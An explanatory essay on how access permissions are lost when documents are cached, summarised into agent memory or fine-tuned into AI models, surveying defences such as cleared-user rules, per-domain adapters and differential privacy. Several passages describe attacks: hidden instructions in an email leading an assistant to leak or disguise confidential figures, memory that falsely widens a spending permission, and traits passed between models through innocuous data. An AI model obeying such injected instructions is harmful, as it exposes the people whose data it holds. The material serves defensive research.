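# Permissions that outlive their grant when information is distilled into an AI system

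## What a permission covers and how it gets lost

An AI system that works on people's behalf needs their information, such as a calendar, a customer file or a folder of contracts. The people who supply it usually limit who may use it, for how long and for what job. Computers have enforced such limits on stored documents for more than half a century. The limits are harder to enforce in AI systems, which also keep things made from documents, including cached copies, summaries, learned behaviors and the numerical weights that training adjusts. The limits on a document seldom carry over to what a system has made from it, so the information can still affect what the system does after the permission ends.

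A plain example became public in February 2025. In August 2024, researchers at Lasso, an Israeli company that sells security for generative AI, saw a LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on private repositories (stores of program code) on the hosting site GitHub. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reports that the repository had once been public, and that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed it then. Its owner had since closed it, and GitHub now returned an error page. ChatGPT could only guess at its contents from its name. The researchers then tried one of Lasso's own repositories, which had briefly been public by mistake, and Microsoft Copilot returned its real contents.

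The cause was Bing's cache, not the weights of any model: Bing had kept snapshots of the pages it indexed, and Copilot could still reach them. Lasso inferred this from outside Microsoft, but the inference is a good one because its researchers could retrieve the same kind of page from the cache themselves. They listed the repositories that organisations had made public at any point in 2024, picked out those that GitHub no longer served, and recovered data from 20,580 of them, affecting 16,290 organisations. Those counts measure what the cache held, which matches what Copilot could reach only if Copilot had access to all of it.

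Microsoft rated the problem "low severity" and called the caching acceptable, according to TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025). That view has some merit, because the code had been public and anyone could have kept a copy. But the cached pages also exposed more than 300 tokens, keys and other secrets, and an owner who checked GitHub would have seen an error page and assumed the code was no longer accessible. Microsoft closed the cache to the public in December 2024, according to TechCrunch, or in January 2025, according to Lasso (2025), but Copilot still had access to it. On 14 January the researchers asked Copilot for code from another repository that had disappeared from GitHub, and Copilot supplied it.

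### The three limits of a grant

A grant is permission to use information, given by someone entitled to give it. Its scope defines who may use the information, for how long, and for what purpose. Revocation ends a grant, either before or at the end of its term. For example, an organisation that makes a repository public grants everyone permission to read it, and revokes that grant if it closes the repository.

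Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder. It defines an access control list as the list of those authorised to have access to some object, such as a file. (Some systems instead give the user an unforgeable token, called a capability.) When a program tries to read a file for somebody, the operating system looks for that person on the file's list and refuses if the name is missing. This enforces the limit on persons. It also roughly enforces the limit on time, because once the owner removes a name from the list, that person's next attempt to read the file fails.

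Time limits on a permission are hard to enforce even in ordinary computer systems. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who wants to allow access only on weekdays between nine and four. The standard facilities of their day could not express that rule, so someone had to program it separately. They also describe an owner who revokes access while a colleague has the file open. Letting the colleague finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the colleague off may ruin legitimate work. Still, the system can check the permitted hours and any revocation each time someone reads the file.

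A permission can also limit what information is used for, but the system has no point at which to check that limit. Saltzer and Schroeder call this problem "putting strings on information". In their example, a taxpayer shows income figures to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. A file's access list can record that the adviser may read the figures but not alter them. It has no entry for the purpose of the reading, and the adviser can misuse the figures later without accessing the file again. The taxpayer's complaint is that the information left the setting in which it was shared, which is the concern of the theory of contextual integrity. Computer systems that enforced such limits were rare in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed that "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" might provide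 some of the protection instead.

### From the document to the weights

An AI system can use a document in several ways, and the access control list fares differently in each.

The mildest is **retrieval**, in which the system fetches documents when someone asks a question and places them in the prompt the model answers from. Each document still has its access list at that point, so the software can check whether the asker is on it. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's workplace assistant, surfaces only what the user already has permission to view. The limits on who may see a document and for how long both survive, provided that the system checks the current list and does not serve an old copy of the document, as happened with the GitHub repositories. Faults in the permissions survive too. John describes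 company-wide sites and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Such overly broad access did less harm when an employee had to search for hours to find a stray file.

Once text is in the prompt, it is no longer attached to the list of people allowed to read it. In *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) imagine that Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob. If the retrieval step checks only Alice's permissions, passages that Bob is not allowed to read can enter the prompt and shape the draft that goes to him. Bob can cause this deliberately by hiding instructions in his email, and the attack can succeed even when people review both the email and the reply. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the system must check the permissions of everyone in the exchange.

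The limit on purpose can also be lost. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked confidential, despite policies meant to block it. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the limit on who could read them still held. The error broke a rule about which tool could process the text, which a list of permitted readers cannot express.

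A longer-lived problem begins when the system **summarises the document into memory**. The summary is derived state, meaning anything that a system makes from a source and keeps. Bing's snapshots were derived state in its simplest form, a word-for-word copy. Summaries, stored skills, habits and weights hold distilled information, which is information that the system has turned into another form. (The term is wider than "model distillation", the practice of training one model on another's outputs.)

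A summary of a document is a new record, governed by the memory store's rules. It keeps the gist of the document and may keep a pointer to the source, if the designer included one. By default, it does not stay linked to the document's access list, so removing a name from that list changes nothing in the memory. Zhou and Zhang (2026) write in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that revocation can block future reads of a source, but information the system has already stored needs separate controls on its use and release.

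Those controls depend on provenance, the record of which sources went into a piece of derived state, and summarising tends to discard it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on AI agents with lasting memory and found that research focuses heavily on storing and fetching. Only 72 of the works dealt with what authorises a stored item to influence an action, and 27 with any way of rolling back its effects. Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a map and not a census, so the counts indicate where researchers have put their effort but are weak evidence of how many products have the fault.

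One safeguard is to write the limits into the memory along with the content. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests how well this works when a language model writes the memory. One model reads an organisation's history in instalments and keeps a memory of it. Another model sees only the memory and decides whether to carry out a request. In one case, an approver allows a buyer to spend up to $6,000 with a caterer on lunches and coffee, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record with no authority over the permission lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The first model adds that category to the stored permission, so an order for refreshments now looks valid.

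These errors were common even without an attacker. Where models updated structured records one instalment at a time, the memory falsely recorded authority for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, and the acting model went ahead in 99.0% of the trials in which it found such authority. Unauthorised actions averaged 27.7% under this method but 0.8% when the writing model saw the whole history at once, which suggests that repeated rewriting causes the errors. The 99.0% comes from acting models that Cerruti and colleagues had picked because they followed correct memories without a single mistake, so it measures how reliably such models obey the memory even when it is wrong. The histories are also constructed, and the permissions in them cover purchases, trades and changes to computer systems, not the reading of documents. But a limit on reading would pass through the same process, and after a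 model has restated it several times, it may no longer match the limit that was set. *ClawMMU* (2026) proposes keeping the limits in labels attached to each piece of memory, so that a summary may go only where all of its sources may go.

**Fine-tuning** separates information from its list most completely. Engineers train an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of data, in this case the documents, adjusting its weights so that it predicts their text better. Each document shifts many weights a little, and its effects combine with those of many other documents in the same weights. The model can then answer without the documents, so nothing triggers a check of their lists.

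*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines a security domain as a set of records that all require the same credentials. Let *W*(*s*) be the weights that data from domain *s* changed during fine-tuning. A user with access to certain domains should receive answers that draw only on *W*(*s*) for those domains and on weights that no domain's data changed. Ordinary fine-tuning pools the data and lets every domain change the same weights, so *W*(*s*) is the same set for personnel files as for cafeteria menus, and an operator can't withhold one without withholding the other.

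In practice, fine-tuning "flattens internal data silos", as Bhatt and colleagues put it. In their example, an employee outside the personnel department who has no access to pay policies learns them from a model trained on the department's files. Filters on the model's output are a weak defence, because they can detect text that looks like a bank account number but not whether an answer derives from files closed to the reader. At most, the access list survives as a record outside the model of which documents were used in training and who could read them at the time.

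An adapter preserves somewhat more of a permission. It is a small set of added weights that engineers train separately and can switch on or off. An operator can leave it off for people who lack clearance, or from a certain date. This keeps the limits on who may use the information and when, but only for the adapter as a whole, because its documents are as thoroughly mixed as in any other fine-tuning. The switch also doesn't control what permitted users do with the answers.

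### How the loss shows

The clearest sign that a permission has lost its scope is that the system gives the information to someone outside the grant, as Copilot did with Lasso's code. Bhatt and colleagues stress that a fine-tuned model can also disclose restricted material in paraphrase. A reader who knows the source will still recognise it, even though a search for matching strings will miss it.

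A system can also reveal something it has inferred. Saltzer and Schroeder raised this possibility for salary files from which users can get averages but not individual figures. Suppose ten employees earn $50,000 on average, one leaves, and the remaining nine average $49,000. The one who left earned 10 × 50,000 − 9 × 49,000, or $59,000, though neither answer broke the rule on its own. An assistant with access to many sources can make such inferences incidentally. It might conclude from a colleague's calendar and travel claims that she is interviewing elsewhere, and mention it. Because no document contains that fact, a check that compares the output with the restricted documents would find no match.

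In other cases the system discloses nothing, but it acts differently because of what it once read. Ding and colleagues note that a stored preference can silently fix the default settings of a tool that an agent uses. In their hypothetical example, a user states a preference and later retracts it, but the agent keeps following it and still scores well on tests of how faithfully it follows preferences. Such influence is hard to find because the information never appears in the output. An auditor has to compare what the system did with what it would have done if it had never held the information.

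### Ana's medical notes

Ana lets her workplace assistant read her medical notes until 31 March so it can schedule her leave. The grant covers only the assistant's use of the notes on her behalf, for that purpose and until that date.

By 31 March the assistant has made three things from the notes. Its memory contains a short summary with her diagnosis, the dates of her appointments and the recovery time she can expect after each. It has a habit of keeping the day after an appointment free of meetings. It also has an adapter, fine-tuned on the sessions in which it used the notes, that switches on when the assistant plans leave.

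## Restricting a model to people cleared for all its training data

Ana's adapter holds information from her medical notes but has no access list of its own. Her employer may be unable to control what the adapter reveals, but it can control who uses it. Bhatt and colleagues turn this idea into a general rule that an organisation may give a user a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document used to fine-tune it. If Alice and Charlie can read all the documents but Bob is barred from one, Alice and Charlie may use the model and Bob may not use it at all.

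The rule assumes that any answer could reveal any training document. Cleared users could have read all the documents anyway, so the model can't show them anything from those documents that they had no right to see. The organisation doesn't need to know how the weights store information or which prompts will extract it, and the rule also protects against extraction methods that haven't been invented yet. This protection depends on accurate access lists and a starting model trained only on public data.

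### The trouble with filters

One objection is that the rule excludes more people than necessary, because a company could instead remove the restricted information from the documents before training, or check the model's answers afterwards, and let everyone use the model.

Cleaning training data usually means removing names and account numbers, or deleting repeated passages, which models memorise more readily. This makes a model less likely to reproduce a particular string, but it doesn't limit what else the model learns. Much of what a company wants to protect, such as a pay policy or a plan to close an office, contains no distinctive string that a filter could search for. If the company removed all such content, it would have no reason to fine-tune the model.

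Output checks can't determine which document an answer came from. If a company trains a model on a public job advertisement and a closed personnel file that give the same pay band, a filter can't reliably determine whether an answer about it is a leak. Bhatt and colleagues therefore call such defences probabilistic, meaning that they succeed only some of the time. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Checking a user's name against a list of people cleared for all the training data gives the same result on every attempt.

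### Choosing the people and the documents

Under this rule, an organisation must decide which documents to train on and who should have the model, and each choice limits the other. A model for the whole company can be trained only on documents that everyone there may read, which may leave out most of the useful ones, while a model trained on all the company's documents may have no permitted users.

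Bhatt and colleagues represent this as a graph, with a point for each person and each document and a line, or edge, from each person to every document that person may read. A biclique is a group of people and a group of documents in which every person has an edge to every document. A model trained on a biclique's documents is permissible if only the people in that biclique can use it. The number of edges in a biclique is the number of people multiplied by the number of documents, so scoring bicliques by this number favors covering more of either.

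Take four documents and three people. A, B and C can read D1 and D2, only A and B can read D3, and only A can read D4. Three bicliques can't take in another person or document without breaking the rule:

| People | Documents | Edges | After B loses access to D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | D1, D2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Still permitted |
| A, B | D1, D2, D3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | No longer permitted |
| A | D1, D2, D3, D4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | Still permitted |

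The first two tie on edge count. One covers everybody but only half the documents, while the other covers three-quarters of the documents but leaves C without a model. The edge count doesn't show which is better for the company, but an administrator can break the tie by setting a minimum number of people or documents.

With three people, anyone can list the options by hand. In a large organisation, finding the biclique with the most edges is an NP-complete problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, their program finds all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It keeps the result with the most edges. This finds the maximum whenever one of the existing lists matches the people in the best biclique, which is likely in a company where a few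 groups govern access to most files. If the administrator already knows who should have the model, one pass through the lists finds every document that all those people may read.

Suppose the company removes B from D3's list after training a model on D1, D2 and D3. The model's weights are unchanged, but B no longer meets the rule and must lose access to the whole model, including whatever it learned from D1 and D2. A can keep using it. To give B a model again, the company must train another one on D1 and D2 alone, which C could use too. If the company does nothing, B can still use a model that may reveal what is in D3.

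### How much training data reaches users

These drawbacks are worth accepting only if fine-tuned models expose their training data. Recent experiments show that they do, but how much they expose depends heavily on what the person asking already knows.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a test with emails from Enron. The experimenters fine-tuned two small open models on 14,500 general emails and 2,000 more that contained phone numbers. They then gave each model the text that came before a number and checked whether it produced the exact digits. Llama-3.2-1B did so for 33.5% of the numbers that had appeared once in training, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B for 44.8%. For numbers that had appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may already have been trained on some of them, but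 that wouldn't explain why repeating a number in the fine-tuning data raised the rate.

Extraction is much harder for someone who knows only the subject. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs from mathematics and coding datasets. They asked each model for questions on a long list of topics. The fine-tuned models reproduced 1.2% to 2.4% of the training questions almost word for word, and 2.3% to 4.2% in substance. Before fine-tuning, the figures were at most 0.5% and 1.3%. The models reproduced fewer questions when they were trained to predict only the answers.

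Some evidence suggests that adapters leak very little. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on scientific papers and ran a plagiarism detector on 1,000 samples from each. When they adjusted all the weights of the smallest version and repeated each training text 20 times, the detector flagged more than half of the samples as paraphrases. With LoRA, a common way of training adapters, it flagged almost none. The Enron experimenters also used LoRA, so the most likely explanation for the different results is the prompting. Wang and Li let the models write freely from only a start marker, while the Enron test supplied the exact words before each number. A colleague who has seen the first page of a restricted letter could prompt the model in much the same way as the Enron test.

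Counts of copied text also miss paraphrases. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared text generated by OLMo 2 with the closest examples in the model's published training data. In one case the model reproduced a maths problem with the same question and solution but different wrong answer choices. The match scored 0.70 when compared by characters, below the usual memorisation threshold of 0.9, but 0.99 when compared by meaning. The paper estimates that character matching undercounts extractable data at least tenfold. Its extraction method requires control over how the model formats a conversation, which users of closed models don't normally have. Near-copies also matter more for some secrets than others, since a paraphrase can disclose a pay policy but a phone number with a wrong digit is useless.

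Suppressing copies may produce more paraphrases. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes an attempt to stop the open model Pythia-2.8B from reproducing its training text. With weak suppression, exact copying fell, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the original without being copies rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. That measure can't separate leaked content from innocent resemblance, so the result doesn't show that leakage increased, only that less copying may not mean less leakage.

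Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one model could pass a trait to another through data that never mentioned it, an effect known as "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models and examined when it works. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything but numbers and separators, fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. When the teacher's animal was the wolf, the share of answers naming it rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the strongest result with the student's standard opening instructions.

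A reader searching those numbers for mentions of wolves would have found none. This supports Bhatt and colleagues in judging data by its source rather than its apparent content. An organisation also has to apply the rule through intermediate models. If a model trained on restricted files writes the training examples for a second model, the second model's users should need clearance for those files too.

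The effect is fragile, though. The wolf figure fell to about 13% when the experimenters left out the opening instructions that the student had seen in training, and the effect disappeared when they adjusted all the student's weights instead of using LoRA. The trait was also a simple preference, and the experiments don't show that a fact from a confidential document could pass to the student in the same way.

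### Differential privacy as an alternative

The main rival to the rule lets everyone use the model but limits what it can learn from any single record. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise during training, so that the same data could produce many different models. Let *X* and *Y* be two sets of training data that differ in one record. Training is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

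P(training on *X* gives a model in *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(training on *Y* gives a model in *S*).

Here exp(ε) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power ε. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference at all. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that a record was or wasn't in the data. With ε = 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, and even a perfect analysis of the model can raise that person's confidence only from 50% to about 52.5%. With ε = 2, confidence could reach 88%. (Practical versions also allow a small probability δ that the limit fails.)

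Bhatt and colleagues object that differential privacy protects one record at a time, while a company's secrets are spread across many. Removing one record can multiply the probability of a given output by up to exp(ε), so removing *k* related records can multiply it by up to exp(*k*ε), and the guarantee for the group weakens to *k*ε. At ε = 0.1, a group of 10 records has a guarantee of 1, which allows an observer's confidence that the group was in the training data to rise from 50% to 73%. A group of 50 has a guarantee of 5, which allows a rise to 99.3%. A merger mentioned in 50 emails may therefore have almost no formal protection, even though each email has a great deal. Restoring the original guarantee for the whole group would require ε = 0.002 for each record, which takes far more noise.

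Defenders of differential privacy can reply that ε describes the worst case and that real leakage is usually much lower. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on German hospital discharge summaries to draft follow-up plans, then tried to extract personal names that appeared only in the inputs. Differential privacy, with ε between 2 and 8, cut the number of outputs matching any name in the records by more than 60%, the largest reduction of the four methods they tried. But training was unstable and results varied considerably between runs.

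That reply gives up part of differential privacy's appeal. At ε = 8, the formal limit for a single record is a factor of nearly 3,000, so the reassurance comes mostly from measurement, which covers only attacks that somebody has tried. The measurement is also rough, because common names can match by chance. In one test, the same Llama model produced 9,638 matches before it had seen any of the records and 11,754 after ordinary fine-tuning.

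A better reply is that an organisation can choose what counts as a record. It could treat everything about a project as one record and add enough noise to hide the whole project. This solves the group problem if someone can identify all the related files, but the noise also hides the information from people who are allowed to see it. For example, a personnel department might fine-tune a model so that its staff can get correct answers about pay, and noise that hides the pay policy from everybody else would prevent that. Differential privacy suits a model that should learn a general pattern, such as how the company formats its reports, but Bhatt and colleagues have the stronger case when a model should know particular documents.

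Differential privacy has one advantage over restricting a model to people cleared for all its training data: it doesn't rely on access lists. If a folder is open to the whole company by mistake, the restriction lets the whole company use a model trained on it, while differential privacy still limits what the model retains from each file.

### Conversations with several people

People other than a model's user may see its answer. When Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, the rule has to cover Alice, Bob and anyone copied on the email. In a shared document, it has to cover everyone who can read the document. Bhatt and colleagues call this participant-aware access control, and it applies both to the files the assistant fetches and to the model that writes the draft.

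In the earlier example, a draft from A to B could use the model trained on D1, D2 and D3, but a draft from A to C could use only a model trained on D1 and D2. If Bob works outside the company, he may not be cleared for any fine-tuned model, and the assistant must then use a public one. If the assistant retrieves a file that Bob isn't allowed to read, it can ask Alice whether to include it, as long as she reviews drafts before they are sent. An assistant that sends emails without review must leave the file out.

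Having Alice review the draft isn't enough, because a message from Bob may contain hidden instructions that lead the assistant to disguise a confidential figure in the reply as an innocuous detail that neither she nor a filter would question. Excluding the file before the assistant writes anything prevents this, since the assistant then has no figure to disguise. However, the check can cover only the recipients known at the time, so it doesn't stop Bob from forwarding the reply to a colleague.

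### The rule in a commercial product

Bhatt and colleagues report that Microsoft uses their biclique shortcut in Copilot Tuning, a service that lets large organisations fine-tune models on their own files. Microsoft's administrator guide describes an early-access preview for customers with at least 5,000 Copilot licences, with wider access planned for April 2026.

The customer chooses which groups should have the model, and the service leaves out any file that those groups can't read. It also suggests other groups that would let it safely include more files. Microsoft, which sells the models, still advises customers in its FAQ to "treat each model as a copy of the trained data", which is the assumption behind the rule.

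The service restricts access less reliably once permissions change. It makes a snapshot of the chosen files and records their access lists at the time of tuning. Later edits to a file don't reach the snapshot, and changing or deleting the original doesn't alter the model. The original's retention and data loss prevention policies don't apply to the snapshot. An administrator can immediately block a tuned agent, or delete it along with its model and snapshot, but someone first has to notice that a permission has changed. Microsoft promises in its overview that tuned agents return only information that users are authorised to access. For what the model learned in tuning, the recorded lists can support that promise only as of the day they were made. Microsoft also tells customers in the overview that they must retrain a model if someone whose data was used to train it makes a valid deletion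 request under privacy law.

### Where the rule falls short

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists change and leave the problem to future work. When a permission ends, their rule can enforce the change only by taking the model away from someone or by training a new one. That may be acceptable for a model built from a few stable folders. In a large company, where people change teams every week, a single removal from a file's access list could affect every model trained on that file. Separate adapters for each source would reduce how much has to be withdrawn, and unlearning aims to remove a document's influence without retraining from scratch.

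The rule also doesn't enforce time limits on the assistant's access. Ana let the assistant use her medical notes until 31 March, but she can read them herself for as long as she likes. Because the rule checks what the user may read, it would still clear her to use the adapter on 1 April. Her employer could fix this by listing the assistant as a separate reader whose access ends on 31 March, and requiring both the user and the assistant to have clearance.

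Restricting a model to people cleared for all its training data would not limit its use to the purpose of Ana's grant. She shared the notes only to schedule her leave. Suppose that in March her employer leaves the adapter on while the assistant suggests projects for her to volunteer for, and the assistant steers her away from the demanding ones because of her diagnosis. The rule would allow this because Ana is the only user, she and the assistant both have clearance for every document, and nobody else has learned anything.

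## Keeping each source in a separate part of the model

In the example with four documents, B lost access to D3 and had to give up a whole model, including what it had learned from D1 and D2. An organisation can avoid this by training a separate part of the model on each set of documents that the same people may read. When someone asks a question, the software looks up their permissions and switches on only the matching parts. B would lose the part trained on D3 but keep the part trained on D1 and D2, without any retraining.

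LoRA adapters suit this purpose because they leave the original model's weights unchanged. Fleshman and colleagues' AdapterSwap uses them to control access and remove data. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, extends the idea to organisations that won't pool their data. Each organisation trains a module on its own data, and an operator can later leave that module out. Jayaraman and colleagues add a formal definition of successful separation and a way to test for it, both of which they say AdapterSwap lacked.

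### Judging an answer by the weights behind it

Let *S*ᵤ be the set of security domains that user *u* may read, and let *W*(*S*ᵤ) be the weights that those domains changed. A response to *u* is "relevant" to *S*ᵤ if the model produced it using only *W*(*S*ᵤ) and weights that no domain changed, whether or not the response suits the question. Access control is correct if every response to every user *u* is relevant to *S*ᵤ.

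The definition concerns weights because an operator can check which weights took part in a computation, but nobody can reliably tell from an answer where its content came from. However, a "relevant" response can still reveal a restricted fact to a barred user if the original model already contained it or a document open to that user mentions it. The definition rules out only leaks through weights trained on the restricted file.

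This narrow definition allows Jayaraman and colleagues to prove that their designs are correct. Each adapter has its own weights, and the system trains them only on records from the domains assigned to that adapter. When a user asks a question, the system switches on only the adapters assigned to that user's domains, so no weight trained on a domain closed to that user can contribute to the answer. The proof assumes that the system identifies users correctly and that they can't alter its record of their permissions.

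### Serving people with several permissions

The simplest design, Activate, has one adapter for each domain. If a user is allowed to read several domains, the system switches on all the matching adapters and averages their activations, the intermediate numbers they compute. The adapters interfere with each other, and Jayaraman and colleagues found that performance collapsed with more than two domains.

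Merge also trains one adapter per domain, but then combines their weights into a single adapter for each combination of domains that users actually have. Quality still falls as the number of merged adapters grows, though more slowly than with Activate. Union avoids the interference by training a new adapter on the pooled documents from each combination. It gives the best results but takes the most computation. Ten domains can form 1,023 combinations, and any one domain belongs to 512 of them. Jayaraman and colleagues expect far fewer in practice, which is plausible where permissions follow people's jobs.

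The designs also differ in how easily an organisation can end a permission. If the owner of a domain withdraws it from everyone, Activate only requires dropping one adapter. Merge requires combining the remaining adapters again, but no new training. Union gives the best answers but is the slowest to put a withdrawal into effect, because the organisation has to discard every adapter whose training data included the domain, then train replacements for any remaining combinations of domains that aren't already covered.

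### Auditing the separation

A proof about a design doesn't show that the software follows it, so Jayaraman and colleagues also propose an audit. The auditor poses as a user with access to *S*ᵤ and asks questions drawn from those domains. The auditor then asks the same questions as a user with access only to *S*ᵥ, a set of domains that has none in common with *S*ᵤ. A score called relv, from 0 to 1, measures how much each response reflects the data in the domains used to produce it. The system *f* achieves an access advantage of α if

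E[relv(*f*(*q*), *S*ᵤ) ⊖ relv(*f*(*q*), *S*ᵥ)] ≥ α.

Here E is the average over questions *q* and choices of *S*ᵥ, and ⊖ is a difference operation, such as subtraction. If the system answers 60% of the questions correctly with the right adapter and 5% with another domain's adapter, the advantage is 0.55.

One version of the audit, the Utility Gap Index, measures this loss of quality when the wrong adapter is on. The other, the Domain Distinguishability Index, uses membership inference, which means statistical tests for whether a model saw a given text in training. The auditor switches on one domain's adapter and tries to tell that domain's training texts from another's. A common score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text from the active domain ranks above one from the other domain, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUC would be a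 failure in a privacy test, but here it suggests that the right adapter is on.

Jayaraman and colleagues ran both audits on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five datasets. When each user had one domain, the accuracy gap reached about 0.50 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on ten topics. On four of the datasets, the average AUC was at least 0.93 for every attack and both models. When users had two domains, the choice of design made a large difference to Llama's accuracy gap:

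| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (questions about weapons) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (Reuters news) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The fifth dataset, PubMedQA, consists of medical articles that a clustering program had sorted into ten artificial domains. Its utility gap was close to zero. Without using any weights trained on a cluster, the model answered users barred from that cluster about as well as users with access. The best attack could still identify the active domain almost perfectly. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that distinguishability is the better audit. That is true for checking which adapter ran, but distinguishability is a poor measure of how much a barred user can find out.

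Both audits also report averages, which can hide a small leak. In the example with 60% and 5% accuracy, if 5% of one domain's documents were included in the training data of another domain's adapter, the wrong adapter would answer about 7.75% of the questions correctly. The advantage would fall only from 0.55 to about 0.52. Jayaraman and colleagues consider an accuracy gap above 0.2 enough to infer that access control is working, so the system would pass while exposing 5% of the first domain's documents.

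An auditor can't assume that separate adapters will always be almost perfectly distinguishable. *PermDoRA* (2026), a study of interference between adapters, reports an average AUC of 0.65 on three SimpleQA domains with a Llama model. Its average accuracy gap, measured against a baseline, was only 0.12. Jayaraman and colleagues had measured an AUC of 0.98 across all ten domains with the same kind of attack, though the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

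### Combining two models to share what is common

Each separate adapter learns only from its own documents. On SimpleQA questions that weren't in the training data, Llama with ten separate adapters gave the exact answer 2% of the time, compared with 17% for a single adapter trained on all ten topics. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the gap to the small amount of data per adapter. Their results on RCV1 support this explanation. With 45,622 training records and only four domains, separate adapters scored 18% and a shared one 17%.

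In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) tried to recover the shared knowledge without the secrets. They divided an organisation's access levels (in effect, its security domains) into two halves and trained a model on each. To write an answer, the system combines the two models' predictions for each next token (a word or part of a word) so that a token is likely only if both models give it a high probability. Both models will have learned how the company words its letters, but if only one half contains the plan to close an office, only the model trained on that half will have learned which office.

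Suppose the next token must be one of 1,000 place names. The model that has read the plan gives Leeds a probability of 90% and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other 999 names. The model that hasn't read it gives every name 0.1%. A plain average of the two would give Leeds about 45% and reveal the secret.

DOMBA first divides each probability by the geometric mean of all the probabilities in the same model. In the informed model, Leeds then scores about 8,910 and every other name scores about 0.99. In the uninformed model, every name scores 1. DOMBA keeps the lower of each name's two scores, which is 1 for Leeds and about 0.99 for the others, and rescales them to add up to 100%. Every name, including Leeds, ends up with about 0.1%.

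Without the division, the system would take the lower of the raw probabilities and rescale those. Leeds would then get about 1%, ten times as much as any other name, and an attacker who could see the probabilities would notice. Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how far the combined model can raise any token's relative probability above its value in either original model. In this example the limit is a factor of about 1.01, and no other way of combining the two models can guarantee a lower one.

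A user who is cleared for the closure plan should still be able to ask about it. The system therefore keeps a separate version for each access level, in which the model that wasn't originally trained on that level's documents is then trained on them. In this user's version, both models have been trained on the plan, while each secret from another level is still in only one model's training data.

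Segal and colleagues tested this on recipes for ten kinds of dish and reviews of 50 films, treating each kind of dish or film as an access level. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They measured security by how well an attacker could distinguish a level's real secrets, such as cast members' names, from substitutes. A score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing.

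| Model | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.61 | 41.55 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| DOMBA | 16.85 | 42.48 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| A separate model for each level | 27.87 | 54.18 | Not tested | Not tested |

DOMBA recovered most of the quality that separate models lost, but it was less secure. A separate model is never trained on another level's documents, while DOMBA's attack score of 0.62 means that some information about the films still leaked. The models were also small (117 million parameters, from 2018). Segal and colleagues chose them so that they would contain little information about the films and recipes beforehand.

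The method works only if no secret appears in both halves. If the legal and finance departments both have files on a merger, their files must go in the same half. In a company where every department shares some secret with another, there may be no safe way to divide the files. Running two models also takes more computation for each answer. Segal and colleagues didn't test the method for users with several access levels.

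DOMBA handles the loss of one person's access well, since the system can give that person another version. Withdrawing a source from everyone is much harder because its documents helped train one of the two original models. Every version depends on both models, so the organisation would have to retrain.

### Blocking a part before it runs

Separate parts protect information only if a part that is switched off does nothing. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, tested this by counting how often restricted parts ran. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. They added 16 private experts to each of two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, then trained this addition on 8,524 examples of using software tools while leaving the original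 model unchanged.

When a request arrives, the system checks an authorisation record that the user's prompt can't alter. A mask then sets the score of every expert closed to that user to minus infinity before the router chooses, so the router can't select a closed expert, whatever the prompt contains. If the record is missing or malformed, the system denies access.

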